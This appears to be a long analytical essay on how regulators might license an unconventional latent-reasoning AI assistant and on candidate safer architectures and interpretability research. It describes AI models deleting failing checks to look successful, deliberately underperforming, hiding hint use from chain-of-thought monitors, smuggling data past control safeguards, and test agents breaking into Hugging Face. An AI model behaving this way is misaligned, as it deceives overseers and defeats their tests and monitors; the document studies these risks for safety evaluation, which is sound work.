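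Suppose a start-up applies for a licence to sell a general assistant that performs about as well as a leading transformer, whether or not anyone could build it today. Like leading transformers, it reads text, writes text and uses a computer, but it is a latent reasoner, which means that it passes a list of 10,000 numbers through the same layers up to 16 times and then writes only its answer. Before training, the developers gave 4,000 of those numbers fixed meanings, such as "medicine", "the user is a child" and "deception", and they trained the network so that each number rises when its concept is present. The other 6,000 numbers have no labels. The assistant therefore has no visible reasoning, but people can look up its labelled internal concepts.

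### What the assistant can do

Most capability tests consist of tasks, a program that gives them to the model, and a way to score the result. In a hacking test like the one with the copied bank network, the program runs each command the model writes and returns the target computer's output, until the model reaches the file or runs out of turns. The assistant can handle text and use tools, so the test would run on it without changes.

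It is harder to make sure that the score reflects everything the model can do. METR found that company safety policies call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. With a transformer, examiners might tell the model to work step by step, let it write more, give it many attempts, or fine-tune it on similar tasks. Extra attempts and fine-tuning should also work on the assistant. Telling it to write out its steps may do little, because it reasons in its loops rather than in the text it writes, so examiners would have to vary the number of loops.

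Suppose the assistant solves 20 per cent of the hacking tasks with 4 loops, 35 per cent with 8 and 55 per cent with 16, and the office restricts any model that solves more than half. An examiner who left the setting at 4 would approve a model that customers could make exceed the limit by changing one number. The start-up would also have to show either that nobody could run the assistant for 32 loops or what it could do at that setting.

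Existing test software may not run an unusual model as its maker intended. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the existing models most similar to the assistant, which pass each token through the same transformer layers several times. ByteDance's Ouro models can vary the number of loops each token goes through, but the standard software the researchers used did not support this, so every token went through every loop. They therefore tested a slightly different model from the one ByteDance designed. A licensing examiner would have to find out whether a difference like this changed the score.

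A low score may also mean that a model is deliberately underperforming. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated ten methods for detecting this. Before examiners could rely on a method that had worked on transformers, they would have to train copies of the start-up's assistant to hide a skill the copies were known to have, and check whether the method detected it.

Even a sound score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The models in the institute's first trends report, which drew on two years of tests, were "primarily general-purpose Large Language Models", according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A record like that lets examiners skip some tests. For example, if every transformer that scored below 60 per cent on a biology quiz had also failed to help volunteers in a laboratory, an examiner might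 excuse a transformer that scored 50 per cent from the expensive laboratory trial. If the assistant scored 50 per cent, it would still need the trial, because nobody would know whether the quiz predicts laboratory results for its design.

Mistakes would be harder to correct because the American hacking benchmark is secret. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). No outside expert could therefore point out that the assistant had not run properly.

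### What it tends to do

Many propensity tests require only a conversation with the system. For example, AISI's RealityTest checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. An examiner could give this test unchanged to the assistant.

Tests of motive transfer less well to other designs. Suppose an examiner asks a model to repair a program that fails 3 of its 50 automatic checks, and the model could hide the failures by deleting those 3 checks. In 100 runs, a transformer deletes them 8 times. The examiner reads its visible reasoning and finds that in 5 of those runs it wrote that deleting them was the quickest way to look successful, while in the other 3 it had mistaken them for duplicates. The assistant also deletes the checks 8 times, but the examiner has no reasoning to read and so can't tell why.

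This makes the assistant harder to correct as well as harder to judge, since a developer would treat carelessness differently from cheating. The examiner could change the situation to try to find out why the assistant deleted the checks. If it still deletes them when their names make clear that they are not duplicates, a mistake is a less likely explanation. But each variation takes more runs, and an unfamiliar model may have motives that nobody thought to test for.

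The tools that search for bad behaviour also need new validation. AISI uses an automatic monitor to count cheating in its tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand, but they still treat its counts as lower bounds. If they used such a monitor on a model that leaves only a record of actions, they would need new hand-checked cases, because the error rates measured on other models might not apply.

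### Whether it refuses dangerous requests

Refusal tests, like China's question sets, use only a model's replies, so they depend very little on its design. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) reports tests of four text diffusion models on three standard sets, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all of which could also be used to test the assistant.

More thorough tests of refusal can depend on how a model generates text. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one refusal does not show that it would always refuse. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) presents a method that follows the possible continuations of an answer, token by token, and calculates the chance that the text becomes harmful within a set length. Suppose a model starts with a refusal 70 per cent of the time and with "Sure" 30 per cent of the time, and half of the replies that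 start with "Sure" turn harmful. The chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, but an examiner who sampled one answer would probably see nothing wrong. The paper tests the method on four language models and 100 kinds of harmful behaviour.

The method works on any model that writes from left to right, which includes the assistant once it starts its answer. It would not work on a text diffusion model, which has no sequence of next tokens to follow, unless somebody defined the same probability over successive drafts.

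Another common measure is how long experts need to get around a model's safeguards. In AISI's tests, this rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time also depends on how familiar the experts are with the type of model. People who have spent three years attacking transformers might need ten hours to get around a new design's safeguards at first, but only two once they had learned how it works. The test could therefore overrate a new design's safeguards, and an office that used it should repeat it after the experts have had time to learn.

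### What its reasoning shows

Reading the model's reasoning is the one step in the review that the examiner cannot carry out at all for this assistant. The examiner could ask it to explain each answer, but it would write the explanation after it had finished reasoning, and the explanation could leave out whatever determined the answer.

The examiner may not see a transformer's full reasoning either. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI gives outside users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A regulator would need special access to the original text before this test could favour the transformer.

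The study of looped models is the most direct evidence on how visible reasoning changes when a design moves some of the computation inside the model. These models still write out their reasoning, but they do more internal computation for each token. Wang and colleagues gave them questions in eight subjects, along with a hint such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether the tested model had admitted to relying on the hint. In the harder versions, the instructions told the tested model not to reveal that it used the hint.

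Their score allows for the fact that a model may solve a question without help. If p₀ is the share of correct answers without the hint, p₁ the share with it, and m the share of correct answers with the hint in which the monitor noticed its influence, then

score = min(m ÷ ((p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁), 1)

Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time without the hint and 80 per cent with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint must be due to the hint. If the monitor notices the hint's influence in 30 per cent of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

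When the researchers doubled the number of loops in the smaller Ouro model from 4 to 8 and told it to conceal the hint, its score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 per cent on engineering. Its score stayed roughly the same in the other five subjects. The model did not get worse at answering the questions or write noticeably less, so neither explains the fall.

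A comparison with ordinary transformers gave a different impression. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model from another developer, averaged 79 per cent under the same instructions, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66 and 79 per cent. The models differed in training data and much else, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on a single model. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post in which Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than normal ones in one setting. Extra internal computation can apparently hide reasoning but does not always do so, and a regulator could not safely assume either result from the architecture alone.

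The study also shows how poorly a test can fit other designs. The researchers wanted to include Huginn, another looped model, but it rarely used the hints and did not reliably follow the instructions. They left out coding and agent tasks because these were too hard for the looped models that anyone can download. The largest model whose loops they varied has only 2.6 billion parameters. Licensing would concern far more capable systems doing the kinds of task that the researchers left out.

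### Less dependable reasoning in current models

An examiner who failed the assistant for its lack of visible reasoning would be applying a standard that transformers meet less well each year. In March 2026, OpenAI found it reassuring, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, that models had so little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By November, its researchers expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

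The November study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), looked at two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The study calls both signs imperfect proxies for whether a monitor would catch anything, but both suggest that these changes could make models harder to monitor.

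According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and found that it could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics is not the same as planning a crime, but models can now do much longer reasoning that nobody can read.

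*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on those tests, says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Licensing offices therefore have no full substitute for their most informative test as it gets worse.

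Whether a rule favouring ordinary transformers would preserve readable reasoning depends on why Astra needs to write so little. Wang and colleagues describe two explanations: a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and need fewer notes, or Astra may have looped layers, as some observers speculate. The rule might preserve readable reasoning for a while if looping is the cause, but if capability is the cause, it would keep out latent reasoners and readable reasoning would fade anyway. OpenAI's study found effects of both kinds, so a rule about architecture could at best slow the decline. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report on this.

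Visible reasoning can fail as a safeguard in several ways. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If each condition held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 77 per cent. Separate indicators would at least let an office see which condition had failed first and whether anybody could repair it.

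A licensing test tied to visible reasoning may therefore need replacing even if every applicant submits a transformer. This weakens the argument for refusing the assistant a licence only because it fails such a test, though it does not make the assistant any safer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under that definition, the start-up could offer the assistant's labelled concepts as evidence if they are reliable.

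### What happens inside it

Examiners can look for signs of a dangerous aim in a model's internal numbers. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise from those numbers whether, say, the model is lying. Probes need examples of honest and dishonest behaviour and access to the model's internal numbers, but not attention or any other part specific to transformers.

Some evidence suggests that such tools still work when the architecture changes. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three techniques developed for transformers on Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV. Both designs carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. One technique steers a model's output by changing its internal numbers, another reads its developing prediction partway through the layers, and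 the third recovers what a model knows after researchers have trained it to give false answers under certain conditions. Most of the techniques worked. The models were small by current standards, and none reasoned in a loop before answering, so the result is encouraging for the assistant but does not establish that the tools would work on it.

The assistant's labels should make inspection easier, but no standard test checks whether such labels are accurate. The office would have to devise one with at least three parts. First, examiners would check that the "deception" number rises when the assistant deceives and stays low otherwise. Second, they would force the number up or down to see whether the assistant's behaviour changes, because a number that rises with deception may not control it. Third, they would train a probe to detect deception from the 6,000 unlabelled numbers. If the probe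 detected deception while the labelled number stayed low, the network would be representing some deception outside the part that people can read.

Even a label that passed these checks might be of limited use as an alarm. Suppose it rises in 96 per cent of deceptive conversations and 4 per cent of honest ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations, the alarm would go off in 960 of the 1,000 deceptive ones but also in 39,960 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 43 would be real. Staff could not read all the flagged conversations, though another model could sort them. A probe on a transformer has the same problem, so the accuracy an office demands should depend on what the alarm is for.

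Internal inspection has so far played little part in the investigation of serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report. The post quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". If the start-up's assistant had caused the incident, the investigators would have had its actions and messages but no written reasoning, so they would have depended on the labels, which nobody had ever used to investigate a serious incident.

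### Which safety arguments carry over

After the tests, the start-up has to argue that the results show its assistant is safe enough. The best-known catalogue of such arguments is *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen. Its first three arguments, inability, control and trustworthiness, correspond closely to the three that Buhl and colleagues describe. It adds a fourth, deference, for much more powerful systems. The developer of such a system might rely on AI advisers whose judgement has proved credible.

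None of these arguments mentions the transformer, but each needs evidence for its premises, and some of that evidence is much easier to get for a familiar design.

| Argument | Premise | Would it hold for the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The developer has listed the main ways the model could cause the harm | Mostly, since the list concerns attackers and their targets |
| Inability | A model able to cause the harm would also pass the test tasks | Probably, for practical tasks; less surely for quizzes |
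| Inability | The tests drew out the model's full ability | The start-up must show this afresh |
| Control | Safeguards outside the model block harmful actions | Yes |
| Control | A monitor would notice a harmful plan | Only from actions or internal states |
| Trustworthiness | Written reasoning reveals the model's aims | No |
| Trustworthiness | Inspection of the model's workings reveals its aims | Perhaps better than for a transformer, if the labels are true |
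| Deference | The AI adviser can judge this model reliably | Unknown if the adviser has judged only transformers |

Inability arguments carry over best to other designs. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues, provides a template for one about hacking. The developer identifies how a model might contribute to serious cyberattacks, designs tasks to test each route, specifies the test conditions, and uses the results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The start-up could follow all of these steps, but it would have most trouble showing that nobody could get much better performance from the model than the examiners did.

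A regulator could allow for that uncertainty with a wider margin. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 50 per cent, and better prompts and fine-tuning have never raised a transformer's score by more than 15 points after release. A transformer that scores 30 per cent would pass. The assistant's design has no such history, so the regulator might assume a possible gain of 30 points and reject the same score. This difference in treatment would be defensible, and it would shrink as people gained experience with the design. Whatever the architecture, once a model can do the dangerous thing, its developer can no longer rely on the argument that it can't and must make a different case for its safety.

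Control arguments carry over in part. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes a company that wants to show that a language model working inside it will not smuggle out data. A red team plays a hostile model and tries to defeat the safeguards. The company must show that the team drew out the model's full ability to do this, that the safeguards will work as well in use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. All three claims make sense for the assistant, though the red team would have to learn how to direct a model it could not read.

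The start-up could calculate how much risk the loss of visible reasoning adds. If a monitor that sees both actions and reasoning misses 5 per cent of harmful attempts, and one that sees only actions misses 20 per cent, the assistant carries four times the risk. The start-up could make up the difference by having a person approve the riskiest actions. If that person catches three quarters of the attempts the monitor misses, the share missed falls back to 5 per cent. The assistant would then be as safe as the transformer, but slower and more expensive to run.

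Arguments that a model is trustworthy vary the most in how well they fit other designs. One that rests on a transformer's written reasoning can't be made for the assistant. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, relies on training in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. If success in the debates goes with honesty, and the model stays honest after release, the developer has grounds to trust it. The judge assesses what the debaters write and doesn't need to see how they arrived at it, so the assistant could in principle be trained the same way. Nobody has shown that this training makes either latent reasoners or powerful transformers honest.

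The developers' own safety cases are still unfinished. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The company's November study calls monitorability "a core pillar" of these cases. The study accepts that monitors could watch actions or internal activity, but says OpenAI has so far also relied on chains of thought. If a regulator copied OpenAI's current approach, the start-up would have to replace the chain-of-thought part of the argument with its labelled concepts and persuade an examiner who had never accepted such evidence before.

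The start-up would probably have to write many of the missing tests itself, which would give the examiner reason to be suspicious of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that AI safety claims already depend entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. With a transformer, independent researchers can at least compare the company's results with their own tests of similar models. But nobody outside the start-up would have checked whether its "deception" number measures deception, so the office would have to trust the applicant or pay a second team to repeat the work.

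These choices may soon become harder to change. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help work out practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", although the institute does not want to impose requirements itself. If a resulting standard requires a chain of thought, the start-up will not be able to submit its labels for testing, and some future transformers may pass even though the examiner can no longer learn much from their reasoning.

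## Whether safer architectures exist and what holds them back

The assistant in that example is hypothetical, but a company has built a language model on much the same principle. Researchers have proposed several other designs that they expect to be easier to understand or control. Lock-in matters for safety only if at least one of these designs can do useful work.

A design is safer, as the term is used here, if it gives people better grounds for predicting what a model will do or a more dependable way to limit it. Some of the candidates are transformers, and a design that differs from a transformer is not necessarily safer.

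### Transformers with most connections removed

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (one of the network's simple processing units) takes input from thousands of others, so it is hard to trace why the model wrote a particular word. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on computer code and removed nearly all of these connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

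They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two answers each, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

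The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and a test confirmed this. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. A regulator would value this kind of result because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism instead of relying on tests to find it by chance.

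The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. The researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. Even at this size, each of the three circuits they explained in full took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. That strengthens the claim about readability, but the models were still small.

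Sparse models may prove more useful for examining ordinary models than for replacing them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary transformer, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other mark. They suggest building a companion sparse model that covers only deception or refusal, as evidence for a safety case.

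### Models that must pass through labelled concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters in which every prediction passes through concepts that people can read. Put simply, the model has to represent its internal state as a mixture of concepts before it chooses the next word, and each concept raises or lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the word "detonator" has a score of 3.0, of which the concept "explosives" contributes 2.4. An engineer can reduce the score to 0.6 by setting that concept to zero, and the model will then probably choose a different word.

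Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to correct a model's harmful answers without retraining it. Staff first find the concepts that produced a harmful answer and the training documents that shaped it. They then suppress those concepts while the model is running. The company's example is a prompt that had led the model to give instructions for explosive devices.

Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also rejects the common assumption that interpretability reduces performance. The company found that ability and interpretability improved together across training runs that differed a thousandfold in compute. This is the most encouraging result for any of the candidates, though it comes from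 the company that sells the model.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy because the bottleneck can discard useful information that none of the chosen concepts covers. Some designers add a second, unlabelled path to carry the missing information, and train the model to keep the labelled concepts out of it. This improves performance, but an examiner then has to check what the second path carries, even though nobody can read it.

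In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic raised the more basic objection that training a model to match labels might teach it to display the right labels while something else drives its decisions. Guide Labs' repairs are partial evidence against this, since suppressing a concept would do nothing if the concept had no effect. But the repairs do not show that the labelled concepts are the only cause of what the model writes, and anything a model concealed would most likely be outside those concepts.

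### Prediction without goals

The remaining candidates change a system's purpose more than the arrangement of its layers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

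The averaging is supposed to make the system cautious. Suppose somebody asks whether a proposed action will cause serious harm, and the system has three theories. The first has a probability of 70 per cent and predicts no risk. The second, at 25 per cent, predicts a 2 per cent risk, and the third, at 5 per cent, predicts a 60 per cent risk. The average is

0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.035, or 3.5 per cent.

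A system that used only its most probable theory would have given an estimate of zero. Bengio and colleagues propose putting a predictor that considers several theories between an ordinary AI agent and the world, where it would block any action whose estimated risk was too high.

The safety claim is that a system without goals has no motive to deceive or resist people. But anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Also, nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the result, and it might be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trained Scientist AI, so only argument supports its safety claim. The plan would allow LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to build the parts out of transformers.

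*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will comply. For the laboratory robots in earlier examples, the statement might be that the chance of a live virus leaving its sealed cabinet stays below one in a million per year. The verifier would check the robots' control program against a model of the cabinet, the robots and the staff.

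The guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. If the engineers forgot that the cabinet's seal wears out, the proof would be valid and the virus could still escape. Existing proofs also concern small systems or narrow properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Later tools can handle much bigger networks, but they are mostly used to show that slightly changing an image will not change the label a network gives it. Nobody has a comparable proof for the open-ended behaviour of a general assistant.

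*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system that combines a world model with a planner. The system generates several courses of action, predicts the outcome of each with the world model, and scores the predictions with a cost function. It then takes the action with the lowest cost. Engineers would build some costs in permanently, such as a very high one for moving a robot arm quickly near a person. LeCun argues that this makes the system controllable, because it can do nothing except minimise the costs it was given.

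The best public test of the idea measured ability. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta that included LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot footage. The model could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The experiment did not test whether permanent costs keep a capable system safe.

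Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's plan leaves the hard part unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a cost function that a powerful planner could not satisfy in some disastrous way. A supervisor also cannot simply look at the planner's predicted future, because V-JEPA 2 predicts lists of numbers that summarise a scene rather than pictures of it. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers, so a rule restricted to transformers would also cover LeCun's alternative to large language models.

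### New designs that may be harder to inspect

Several start-ups, including Inception, Liquid AI and Pathway, are developing alternatives to the standard transformer, mainly to make models faster or cheaper to run. Safety is rarely the reason for these designs, and some remove things that people now use to understand a model.

A state-space model such as Mamba loses the record of where its information came from. A transformer keeps a separate entry for every earlier token, and its attention scores show which entries it drew on at each step. Those scores are an imperfect guide to what influenced the answer, but a state-space model has no equivalent. It compresses everything it has read into a running summary of fixed size, so after 100,000 words the sentence that determined its answer is mixed in with all the others. This makes inspection harder but not impossible, since most of the transformer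 inspection tools that Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried on such models still worked.

Latent reasoning loses more of what an inspector could read. A transformer that writes one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of readable information to its next step. A latent reasoner that passes on 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each can carry up to 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much, none of it in words. Most of that capacity may go unused, but an inspector can't tell in advance which part matters.

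Latent reasoning has produced mixed gains in ability so far in small experiments. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, compared latent with written reasoning in a version of GPT-2. The latent version solved 97 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, against about 78 per cent with written reasoning, but only 34 per cent of school mathematics problems, against 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that extra internal loops made one model harder to monitor in three of eight subjects, which suggests that such loops can make a model less safe even when it still writes out its reasoning.

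Text diffusion models draft in words, so people can read every stage, but the model does not have to write its reasons before its conclusion. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, found that on one set of mathematics problems up to 97 per cent of answers were already correct halfway through the refinement. Text that the model fills in after settling on an answer may explain that answer without having produced it. Yet diffusion need not make a model opaque, because Guide Labs has tested its concept module on diffusion models as well as on models that write one token at a time. A design's novelty does not determine whether people can inspect it, so a rule that used either as a proxy for the other would get several of these cases wrong.

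### Whether ordinary transformers are easier to understand than researchers thought

The case for any alternative also depends on how bad the present design is. Until recently most specialists believed that the neurons of a large network mixed unrelated concepts. The usual example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If neurons did mix concepts this way, people would have to separate the concepts in a network before they could study it, usually by training a second network to approximate the first.

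Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that it was mistaken. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the post, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

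Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron signals raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron did, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

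Anthropic published independent support in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent something related to the fact.

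These results make it less likely that the transformer is hopelessly opaque, and they suggest that ordinary changes in architecture affect how easy a network is to understand. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements, without changing its size or training data, the share of easily understood neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99 or 100 per cent. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, and the extra clarity was an accident. If a rule had fixed the details of the 2014 design, researchers might still believe that networks are naturally hard to understand.

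#### From readable neurons to safe models

Readable neurons are far from enough to make a model safe. A large model still uses far too many neurons at each step for people to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within Goodfire's error limit of 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If a person needed five seconds to read each neuron's description, a single token of the largest model's output would take almost 400 hours. AI could do the reading, but the developer would then have to show that the AI reader was reliable.

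The same analysis suggests that Goodfire's figure is somewhat flattering. The model has one expert that handles every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent.

Knowing what each neuron stands for also doesn't show what the neurons do together. Neurons for "server", "password" and "delete" would be active whether a model was repairing a hospital's computers or attacking them. To tell which, an inspector would need to know how the signals combine. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting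 but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Cammarata agrees that it is not a full solution.

Interpretability methods can also find patterns that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. It reports that many standard techniques produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation should therefore have to beat the one that the same method gives for a random network. Goodfire and Anthropic both took some precautions of this kind. Goodfire compared its results with random directions inside the model, and Anthropic tested its hypotheses by switching neurons off.

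Interpretability has produced useful but modest practical results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the field, with plain instructions or fine-tuning often steering models better than interpretability methods do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether any of this applies to the leading companies' models, because the companies keep their architectures secret.

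If people can learn to read ordinary transformers, locking in the transformer would do less harm, and a licensing rule that required inspection would not have to exclude it. But methods for reading neurons in today's transformers would also add to the tools that new designs lack.

### What holds alternatives back without a licence

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, is the best-known explanation of why good ideas in AI can fail. It argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its time. Neural networks are an example. Researchers had worked out the main methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran too slowly on ordinary processors to produce impressive results. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same job with two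 such cores and four graphics chips designed for video games.

Sparse transformers are poorly suited to current graphics chips. A layer in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero needs, in theory, a thousandth of the multiplications. But graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. The chip must either multiply all the zeros as well or fetch isolated numbers from memory, which is slow. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think that scattered weights will probably never be as efficient as solid blocks. A chip designed for scattered weights might do better, but Hooker cites an estimate that developing a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. Few investors would pay that for a design with no large models to run on it.

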